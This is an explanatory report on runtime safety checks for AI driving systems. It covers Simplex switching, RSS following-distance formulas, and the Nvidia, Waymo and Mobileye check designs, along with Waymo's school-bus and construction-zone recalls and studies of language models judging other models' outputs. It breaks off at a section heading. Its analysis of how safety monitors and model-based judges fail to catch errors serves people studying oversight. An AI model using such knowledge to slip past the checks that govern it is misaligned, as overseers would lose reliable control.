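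The decision module has to switch before the lorry is 50 metres away, because it checks only at intervals. A common method shrinks the recoverable region by the most the system could change before the next check. Suppose the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the car can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, and it would then need 51.5 metres to stop. The module should therefore switch when the lorry is about 53.5 metres away.

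Engineers have to design the rule for switching to the fallback separately for each use, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out for systems that contain deep learning. The system switches too late if they overestimate what the fallback can handle, and needlessly if they underestimate it. In traffic, what the fallback can handle also depends on what other drivers do, so the rule has to include assumptions about them.

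### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of such assumptions written as mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They started from the premise that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a busy highway can't stop others from driving into it. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, provided that other drivers behave within reasonable limits.

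The simplest rule covers one car following another in the same lane. The worst case is that the lead car suddenly brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- d, the gap between the front of the following car and the back of the lead car
- v, the speed of the following car
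- u, the speed of the lead car
- ρ, the response time of the following car
- a, the most that the following car accelerates during the response time
- b, the least that it brakes after that
- B, the most that the lead car brakes

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared. During the response time the following car covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.375 metres by accelerating. It is then travelling at 21.5 metres per second and needs 57.8 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, which the car covers in just over two seconds.

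The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing one at a time shows:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Following car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, instead of 4 | 23.9 m |
| Lead car brakes at up to 10 m/s², instead of 8 | 48.2 m |
| Lead car is travelling at 15 m/s, instead of 20 | 54.1 m |
| Response time is 1 second, instead of 0.5 | 62.6 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 68.2 m |

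The response time includes the time the check takes. If the car had to wait 3.75 seconds for a verdict, as with one of the language models that judged Alpamayo's stated reasons, the formula would require a gap of 193 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the following car may drive in any way within the acceleration limit during the response time. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the lead car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for cars following one another.

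Other rules cover cutting in, right of way, areas with limited visibility and avoiding a crash without causing another. For each nearby car, the software works out how much acceleration the rules allow, and it applies the strictest limit. This can be fast because the software doesn't have to check every combination of what the other drivers might do.

The proof holds only if other drivers stay within the limits it assumes. If the lead car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared, a following car that kept exactly 43.2 metres could be five metres short. Setting B very high would remove this risk, but the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because choosing them means deciding how much risk a careful driver may take.

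### Nvidia's two driving systems in the Mercedes CLA

Nvidia's design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA is the industrial version closest to Simplex. In January 2026, Nvidia described an AI stack (a set of driving software) that does the core driving and a "classical safety stack" that runs in parallel. The AI stack is end-to-end, meaning that developers train it as a whole, from sensor data to driving action.

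Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, explained how the two work together in a keynote the same month, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets the AI drive if it is confident that the AI can handle the situation safely, and otherwise the classical stack takes over. Huang said the company had spent six or seven years building the classical stack so that engineers could trace everything it does. He said the company has it because "nobody knows until you drive it forever" whether a system trained end to end is perfectly safe.

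Nvidia's public descriptions leave out the switching rule, which is the most important part of a Simplex design. Huang didn't explain how the evaluator measures confidence. If the evaluator uses the AI's own estimate, the check isn't independent. The descriptions also don't give the margin for switching, or how often the classical stack takes over and how often it does so needlessly. Nvidia says elsewhere that the two stacks provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, which would help with errors in perception, but it doesn't show how independently they perceive the road.

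The driver also serves as a check on the CLA, whose system is Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it at all times and remains responsible. In October 2026, La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that the city-driving version had launched in China and North America and would reach Stuttgart and Munich at the end of the year. Rivers (2026) reported in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S.* that hands-free highway driving became available in the US in November. A driver with no hands on the wheel can still intervene, but probably not within the half-second of the RSS example.

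Nvidia's statements conflict on whether the AI in the CLA is Alpamayo. Huang's keynote suggested that it is, and an undated Nvidia product page says Alpamayo "is deployed on the E2E stack". But The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reported in January that the company meant Alpamayo to act as a "teacher" in the cloud, with smaller versions eventually running in cars. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a page written for AI systems that answer questions about the product, is the most specific source. Last updated in August, it lists "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" as a common error.

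According to that page, the published models are too large for the car's computer and are used to train smaller "student" models, which run on Nvidia's Thor chip. Nvidia expected the first production cars with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027. It doesn't list Mercedes among the companies it associates with Alpamayo, and the CLA that Huang described uses an older chip, Orin.

The CLA on sale therefore almost certainly doesn't run any of the Alpamayo models that researchers have tested. It could run a smaller model trained with Alpamayo's help, or receive one in an update, but Nvidia has published nothing that establishes this. The mismatches between Alpamayo's reasons and paths are evidence about a type of model and don't show a fault in this car.

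### Waymo's AI-based safety layer

The check matters more in Waymo's robotaxis, which have no driver to take over. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, says a generative model produces the car's paths and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies them. In August 2026 Waymo added that this layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision.

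Waymo also called the layer "AI-based", and said it uses reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". It doesn't say which parts are learned. Probably the hard limits are fixed and learned software makes some of the judgements needed to apply them. For example, the minimum gap to a cyclist can be a fixed number, while a trained model predicts where the cyclist will be in two seconds. If this is right, Waymo's layer differs from the trusted part of a classic Simplex system, which engineers can verify completely.

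A learned check can still be independent of the model it checks if the two share little. Waymo's earlier post gives some reason for concern about how much they share. The car's driving software is based on one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The component of this model that generates paths also predicts what other road users will do and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on these signals, a mistake in the shared model could both produce a bad path and prevent the check from detecting it.

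According to the same post, parts of the model pass information to one another as long lists of numbers that people can't interpret, but the model also produces an explicit record of objects, their properties and the layout of the road. This record makes a planned path easier to check because software can test the path against it, for instance by measuring the path's distance from each object. Such a check protects against bad planning more than against bad perception, since an object the model missed won't be in the record.

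Waymo doesn't say what the car does after the layer rejects a path. The car might request another path, use a simpler planner or brake. Waymo also gives no figures for how many paths the layer rejects, how many of those were unsafe, or how many unsafe paths the layer accepts.

### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Aircraft and other critical systems often use three components and follow the majority. This works well for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but there is no majority if one system proposes turning left, another turning right and a third going straight on. In 2024 Mobileye described a more general scheme with three parts, called the primary, the guardian and the fallback. The primary proposes a path or an estimate, such as where the lane runs, and the guardian checks whether that answer is valid. The car uses the primary's answer if it passes this check, and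 otherwise uses the answer from the fallback, a second complete system.

In Mobileye's braking example, a camera is the primary, radar is the guardian and lidar (a laser scanner) is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, whose output must match one of theirs, so the result is the same as a majority vote.

Mobileye states a theorem about the benefit. If each part fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with a probability of the order of ε². The reason is that two parts have to fail together. Either the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, or the guardian rejects the primary, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback is wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives

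3ε² − 2ε³

If each part fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million.

The combination's low failure rate depends on the three parts failing independently. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, such as an odd road layout that confuses all three parts at once, the combination fails about 102 times in a million. That is 34 times as often as with independent failures, although each part is as reliable as before. Using different types of sensor makes common failures less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the software behind each sensor may have learned from similar data.

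Unlike the fallback in Simplex, this one is a full driving system that may itself be wrong and doesn't need complete verification. That makes it more capable than a simple emergency stop, but the safety argument depends on failure rates instead of proof.

Mobileye has published more of its reasoning than Nvidia or Waymo, including the RSS formulas and the rule for combining the three parts. A public 17-page paper sets out Mobileye's criteria, and *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises them. The system must fail no more often than human drivers do and must take no unreasonable risks, with the company disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable. The fusion theorem assumes independence, but Mobileye presents it without measurements to support that assumption.

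Mobileye's public claims can also sound stronger than its proofs justify. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company uses "mathematically provable safety guardrails". The RSS proofs show that a car following the rules won't cause certain crashes, but only if it has correctly measured the positions and speeds of what is around it.

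### What can get past the check

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate errors in sensing from errors in planning, and the RSS rules deal with planning. In the example above, suppose the car's sensors report the lead car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is really 15. The software will accept a gap of 43 metres when the car needs 54. If the sensors miss the lead car, there is no gap to calculate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want at least two independent subsystems to detect each object.

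A check also covers only rules that someone has written. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road. The lane around it may be clear, so a test for collisions and traffic violations would accept a path past the flames. Waymo relies on a language model that also processes images to recognise the danger and suggest another route, so safety in such cases depends on the same kind of model whose errors the checks are meant to catch.

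A written rule can also reject the right path. For example, a check that strictly enforces red lights would reject a path through one even when a police officer is waving traffic on. The designers can write an exception for police officers, but the software then has to recognise the officer and understand the gesture, which again requires a learned model.

Caution also has drawbacks. In dense traffic, other drivers may move into a 43-metre gap, and the car then has to slow down to restore it. Better fallbacks can reduce needless braking. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes designs with several layers of fallback instead of one. Such a car could first ease off the accelerator, then change to a simpler planner, and make an emergency stop only as a last resort.

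### The case for end-to-end driving

Some companies doubt that hand-written structure belongs in a driving system. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, from August 2026, names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Mobileye, which opposes this approach, says its premise is that a system given enough driving data will eventually match or surpass human drivers, without engineers writing code to join separate parts.

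A model that works directly from images can use details that any list of objects leaves out. A list might record a pedestrian's position and speed, for example, but not that she is looking at her phone. A system with fewer hand-built parts may also be quicker to improve and extend to new cities. Waymo accepts much of this argument. It has replaced many specialised modules, an arrangement it called "modular spaghetti", with a few large models, and it trains its own model end to end.

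Waymo objects to relying on such a model alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", and that a car, unlike a chatbot, has no refresh button. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Waymo also argues that it is hard to understand how such systems reach their decisions.

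The point about hallucination is sound, but it applies to Waymo's models as much as to anyone else's, so it supports having a check more than Waymo's particular design. The claim about failed tests is harder to assess because Waymo gives no results. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the outcome. As Axios notes, the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing behind it, and its experience doesn't settle the debate.

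Mobileye argues that a model trained to imitate people will learn common mistakes, such as rolling through stop signs, instead of correct but rarer behaviour. In 2024 it also compared end-to-end driving to ChatGPT's trouble with long calculations, which OpenAI addressed by giving ChatGPT a tool for running code. That comparison is less convincing now because language models have become much better at mathematics. The stop-sign problem remains, though developers can counter it by selecting better examples or by rewarding lawful driving in simulation.

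The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a carmaker can train a model end to end and still check its path, as Nvidia does. They disagree mainly about whether a check prevents more harm than it causes, and the answer may change as models improve.

Suppose a check brakes needlessly 100 times per million hours of driving, and one in 1,000 of these stops leads to a crash, so the check causes 0.1 crashes per million hours. If the model alone would crash once per million hours and the check prevents nine in ten of those crashes, the total falls from 1 to 0.2. But if the model alone would crash only 0.01 times per million hours, the check raises the total about tenfold, to 0.1. The check reduces total crashes only if the model alone would crash more than about once in nine million hours.

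These numbers are invented, and none of the three companies gives the figures needed to replace them. At the 30 miles an hour that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume, nine million hours is 270 million miles. To justify removing the check on these grounds, a company would have to drive several times that distance without it to show that its model was good enough. Reducing needless stops is a safer way to get most of the same benefit.

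## What a robotaxi fleet's record shows: school buses and closed roads

Waymo does not publish how often its onboard checks accept a bad path, but regulators and a school district have documented some of what its robotaxis did on the road. The fleet has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

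According to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), the large model behind Waymo's driving software has three parts: one that merges sensor data, a vision-language model called the "Driving VLM", and a decoder. None of the federal filings on the failures described here attributes them to the vision-language model. The failures are therefore evidence about a complete driving system and its checks, not about language models in particular.

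### From the first video to the recall

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front, near students who were getting off, and left along its other side. After media coverage, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

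The Atlanta incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from the cameras on its own buses. Bus drivers had reported no problems with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By November 20 the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating during school bus hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo declined.

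By then Waymo had identified a cause, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. Waymo's cars are designed not to block priority vehicles, including buses. After a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the way. The fix made waiting for the bus take precedence over clearing the way. Waymo installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17, after what it called "successful validation".

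On November 24 the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles. A recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy. Every car covered by this one already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect and reported no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses.

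### A wrong answer from a remote agent

Five of the 19 Austin violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17. Violations after that date are stronger evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, quotes the district's transport director saying that "another two or three violations" followed. By the middle of January the total was 24.

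The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published preliminary findings on one of these. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the weather was clear. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

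The driving software correctly stopped the car, but the human check overrode it. The agent's wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. A safer design would let one person's answer keep the car stopped but require more than that to release it, such as a second agent's agreement or a clear view of a retracted stop arm. The software fix described in the recall could not have prevented this incident, because it did not address mistaken answers from staff.

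In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA had already asked what role remote staff play around stopped school buses and what criteria they or the car use to decide that it may proceed. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

### The inquiry into whether the fix worked

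On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles, an inquiry into whether an earlier fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

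The fix may have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before November 17, while the following year had roughly 35 school weeks. If the weekly rate of incidents had fallen by 70% and NHTSA had counted them for that whole year, slightly more than half would still have come after the fix. Growth in the fleet would raise that share. The Austin count also suggests a partial improvement. It rose by five violations in the eight weeks after November 20, which included the holidays, or about 0.6 a week, down from 1.5 a week before.

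The public counts are hard to reconcile. NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the software fix, but at least 14 of Austin's 24 violations came before it, so the agency must be using a different set of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency's filing lists eight citations from Austin and keeps the total confidential. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, though Austin also had none until it reviewed its videos.

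### How a fix can pass its tests and still fail

One explanation is that the violations had several causes and the fix removed only one. Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues that Waymo's account doesn't match the videos. The recall describes cars that stop or begin to stop and then set off again too early, but Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars in the videos never visibly stopped or even slowed down. Testing whether a waiting car stays put would not reveal why another car failed to stop.

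Koopman suspects the trouble is connected with a move to end-to-end machine learning, which he expects to handle ordinary driving better but make unusual cases harder to correct. He presents this as speculation, and Waymo mentions in its filing only the change in how its cars predict the behaviour of others.

Tests can also be too small. Suppose Waymo's cars in Austin met 500 stopped school buses a week (an invented figure) and illegally passed an average of 1.5 of them, a failure rate of 0.3%. A test with 100 encounters would have a 74% chance of producing no violations, even if the software had not changed. A four-hour session in a parking lot could hardly have detected a failure this rare. It also couldn't reproduce a busy street where other drivers ignore the bus.

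### Into closed freeway lanes

A second series of failures began on freeways in Phoenix. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five more such events followed on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars better recognize closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and on June 8 decided to issue a recall.

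The recall covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on June 16, began resuming freeway service on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The update improves the recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a construction zone. The report mentions no collisions.

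As with the school buses, the first remedy did not prevent a second round of failures. The April events involved planned closures, which a company can add to its maps in advance. In May the cars also had to interpret the cones in front of them correctly and give them enough weight when choosing a path.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, which is unsurprising because every car runs the same software. The benefit of shared software is that the operator can take the whole fleet off the freeway with one decision.

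### Clear paths that break a rule

Waymo noted in the school bus recall that its cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while driving past a bus. That is probably true, but a collision test is not enough, because the lane beside a stopped school bus is often empty. The law requires drivers to wait because a child may step into the lane a moment later, so a car must stop for the flashing lights even when nothing is in its planned path.

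A check can enforce the rule only if the software has identified the vehicle as a school bus, detected its active signals and determined that the law applies to traffic on the robotaxi's side of the road. Waymo's onboard validation layer, which the company describes as testing every path against traffic law, did not prevent these violations. The filings don't mention the layer, so it is unclear whether it lacked the rule, misread the scene or allowed an exception.

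The recall reports describe different ways of mishandling such a scene. In the school bus defect, the car had recognised the bus and was yielding to it, but a courtesy rule then overrode the rule to wait. The courtesy feature had been in the software before August without causing this problem. In ISO 21448 terms, it was a dormant insufficiency that a change elsewhere in the system activated. Testing only the changed part would not have found it.

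Waymo says its cars entered construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The two causes call for different safeguards. If the car recognised that the lane was closed, a fixed rule against entering closed lanes would have blocked the path, though such a rule could also keep a car from swerving around debris. If the car did not recognise the closure, the rule would have applied only if it had its own source of information, such as a list of closures from the road authority.

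Another recall, from May 2026, concerns cars that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* also gives reductions of 93% for crashes with pedestrians and 86% for crashes with cyclists. Six months and about 100 million miles earlier, Waymo reported reductions of 82% to 92% in its three main crash categories, so the result has been fairly stable.

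These percentages depend on the benchmark, which is an estimate of how often an average human driver would crash over the same distance in the cities where Waymo operates. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. If that is an 82% reduction, the benchmark is about 1,026 crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's national figure for 2013 was much lower, at 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. Compared with that, Waymo would look only slightly better than human drivers. The local benchmark is fairer, because city streets have more junctions and pedestrians than the average American road.

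An estimated 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property never reach the police, whereas robotaxi companies have to report even minor ones. Carscoops concludes that Waymo's cars are probably even safer than the figures indicate. That follows only if the benchmark leaves out unreported crashes, in which case including them would raise the 82% reduction to about 88%. If the benchmark already includes them, the 82% needs no correction, and a comparison with police reports alone would give about 73%.

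Waymo did this analysis itself, but outside evidence broadly agrees. The insurance-industry study mentioned earlier found 68% fewer crashes, a smaller but still substantial reduction. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports on a study in which the gap between robotaxis and human drivers was widest in Phoenix. In April, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs there six times.

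Koopman's main objection is that earlier versions of the software drove most of the miles that Waymo cites as proof of safety. The school bus defect is an example of this limit of road testing, since an update introduced it after Waymo had passed 100 million miles.

### Why the average hides the school buses

Crash statistics leave out illegal passes that hit nobody, so they include none of Austin's 24 violations, not even the one with a student still in the road. They do cover injury crashes like the one in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. According to NHTSA, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school and a Waymo struck the child, causing minor injuries. NTSB investigators found that the car had been travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked before the collision.

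Even if illegal passes sometimes caused injuries, the average would barely change. Suppose the fleet met one stopped school bus every 10,000 miles and passed one in 50 of them illegally. It would make about 540 illegal passes over 271 million miles. If one in 1,000 of those passes injured a child, they would be expected to add about half an injury crash to a total of about 185. The reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

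So the fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse around school buses. Koopman estimates that violations in Austin equaled 12% of Waymo's roughly 200 cars there, compared with about 1% of local human drivers. A robotaxi covers perhaps four times as many miles as a private car, so the ratio per mile would be nearer three to one. Most of the 24 violations also came before the fix, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against Waymo's claim that its updated cars do better than people.

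Human drivers in Austin illegally passed school buses 10,000 to 12,000 times a year before the district put cameras on the buses, and they still do so about 7,000 times a year. But about 98% of the drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second one. Waymo's cars share their software, so their two dozen violations are more like repeat violations by one driver.

Koopman thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, not just on average. Where it isn't, he wants the company to keep its cars out of that situation until it can show they handle it properly. This rule is demanding if "situation" can mean any detail of a scene, since every driver is worse than average at something. But it is reasonable for a stopped school bus, which is common, easy to define, and covered by clear law.

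It is also practical. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for about five weeks after the May failures, but it refused Austin's request to stop during school bus hours. Waymo might not have needed to suspend service citywide for all of those hours. School districts publish the locations and approximate times of their bus stops, and Koopman notes that Austin has apparently had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

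## Deciding how far to rely on a model whose output cannot be verified

After its software failed on freeways, Waymo kept its cars off freeways but let them go on driving in cities. Companies can likewise rely less on any model where it has failed and just as much elsewhere. They often have to, because many outputs cannot be checked independently. For example, no database records which lights a driver meant by "turn off the lights".

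In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) recommend treating a language model as engineers have long treated noisy sensors and faulty programs, by estimating how often it is wrong and changing how much the system depends on it as evidence accumulates.

### Six ways to change reliance

The review lists six ways to do this. The examples in the table are illustrations from recommendation and driving.

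| Name | What the system decides | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Who supplies the output | Another source | A shop uses a model for requests in conversation and a conventional recommender for "more like this" |
| Influence | How much weight the output gets | Other information to combine with it | A film service averages the model's ranking with one based on viewing records |
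| Invocation | When to ask the model | A way to continue without it | A car's planner consults the model only about objects it can't classify |
| Oversight | Whether to check the output | A way to check | A travel app looks up every ropeway timetable but only some café opening hours |
| Persistence | Whether to keep using an output | A way to continue without it | A car drops the rest of a planned path when new sensor data contradict it |
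| Latitude | Which options the model may choose | A way to enforce the limit without the model | A voice assistant may change the target speed only within fixed limits |

As the third column shows, a system can rely less on a model only if it has an alternative. For example, a shop that has scrapped its conventional recommender can't return to it when the model starts to fail.

Restricting the model's options, for example with a prefix tree of catalogue titles, works no matter how often the model errs. So does a check that is sound and always runs, which a vehicle's safety layer is meant to provide. The other adjustments are only as good as the estimate of the model's reliability.

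Samani and Atkeson describe the research on such adjustments as limited, and most of their examples come from laboratory optimisation and robotics. In one, a search program queried a language model for suggestions only when its own search had stalled, and did so sooner if earlier suggestions had helped. Its best results were up to 67% better than those of a program that relied on the model alone. Another program tested the model's suggestions against measurements before using them. Compared with a program that always followed the suggestions, it did equally well when they were good and better when they were bad.

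### A block-stacking experiment from 2023

To show how to estimate reliability, the review uses an experiment with GPT-4, then one of the best models available. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave it 100 problems from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4's first plan was valid for 40 of them.

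The researchers then added a symbolic validator, a conventional program that checks whether a plan follows the rules and reaches the goal. If a plan failed, the validator sent GPT-4 an explanation and GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. This raised the number of valid plans to 88. When GPT-4 checked the plans in place of the validator, only 55 of the final plans were valid.

Some of the improvement probably came from having more attempts. The accuracy of the verdict also mattered, apparently more than the explanation. In a test on 50 problems, a validator that reported only whether a plan was valid led to 37 valid plans, compared with 43 when it also explained the first error.

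Samani and Atkeson point out that the 40% measures the model, while the 88% measures the model and the validator together. A company that records only final outputs can't tell how much the validator contributes, so it may conclude that the model is good enough on its own.

### When a poor judge is worth using

GPT-4 was a lenient judge. Of the 100 final plans in its own loop, 45 were invalid, and it accepted 38 of those. It rejected one of the 55 valid plans. If a robot were about to carry out these 100 plans, having GPT-4 check them first would prevent seven bad plans, at the price of 100 checks and one lost good plan. The checks are worthwhile if

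7B > 100c + G

where B is the cost of carrying out a bad plan, c is the cost of one check and G is the cost of losing a good plan. If a check costs one cent and a lost good plan costs a dollar, the judge is worth using when a bad plan costs more than about 29 cents. An agent that buys groceries would easily meet this condition. But 38 bad plans would still get through, so where a bad plan could injure someone, the judge would be worth using and still far from sufficient.

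The result also depends on how good the planner is. If only five plans in 100 were bad and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would catch fewer than one bad plan and reject nearly two good ones. A judge may therefore stop being worth using as the planner improves.

The figure of 38 out of 45 probably makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. The loop replaced plans that GPT-4 rejected, so the final set consists mostly of plans it had accepted. The loop averaged 3.48 plans per problem, or about 348 in total, of which GPT-4 accepted 92. It must have rejected about 256, and Valmeekam and colleagues don't report how many of those were invalid.

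A larger follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), gives a lower rate. The judge accepted 64 of 345 invalid block-stacking plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15%). When the names in the puzzle were disguised, it rejected almost every plan, whether invalid (395 of 397) or valid (100 of 103). Current models are much better at planning, so these rates don't apply to them, but a designer still has to measure a judge on the kind of output it will check.

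### Models that check descriptions of traffic

No symbolic validator can confirm that a description of a street is complete, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) had three models describe 500 images from Waymo's cars, three times each. Each model then judged whether its captions supported each sentence it had written. About 0.4% of the sentences from OpenAI's GPT-4o were false, and its check accepted 59% of those, though that percentage may rest on as few as 22 false sentences. About 14% of the sentences from LLaVA, an open model, were false, and its check accepted 75% of those.

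A more basic limitation is that the check compares captions with each other and not with the image. Measured against Waymo's labels, GPT-4o's descriptions missed 22% of what they should have mentioned and LLaVA's missed 44%, and deleting doubtful sentences can't add what a description left out, such as a cyclist.

Members of the same group got nearly the opposite result a year later. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA listed the road users in each of 1,000 daytime images from Boston five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four lists supported the first. GPT-4o accepted only 62 lists, of which 57 were correct, and rejected 633 of the 690 correct ones. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct lists accepted and the share of incorrect lists rejected, was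 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The judge probably became so strict because it was judging whole lists instead of single sentences, and one extra car makes two lists inconsistent. The study must also have used a loose standard for a correct list here, since only 7.8% of LLaVA's lists exactly matched the human labels elsewhere in the study. Responses took about six seconds on average, which is too long for a moving car.

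Comparing models with human labels before deployment was more informative. GPT-4o missed 2,123 objects and reported 154 that weren't there. From these results, a carmaker would know that it mainly needs a safeguard against omissions, which checking descriptions for consistency with each other doesn't provide.

### Why a second model often makes the same mistake

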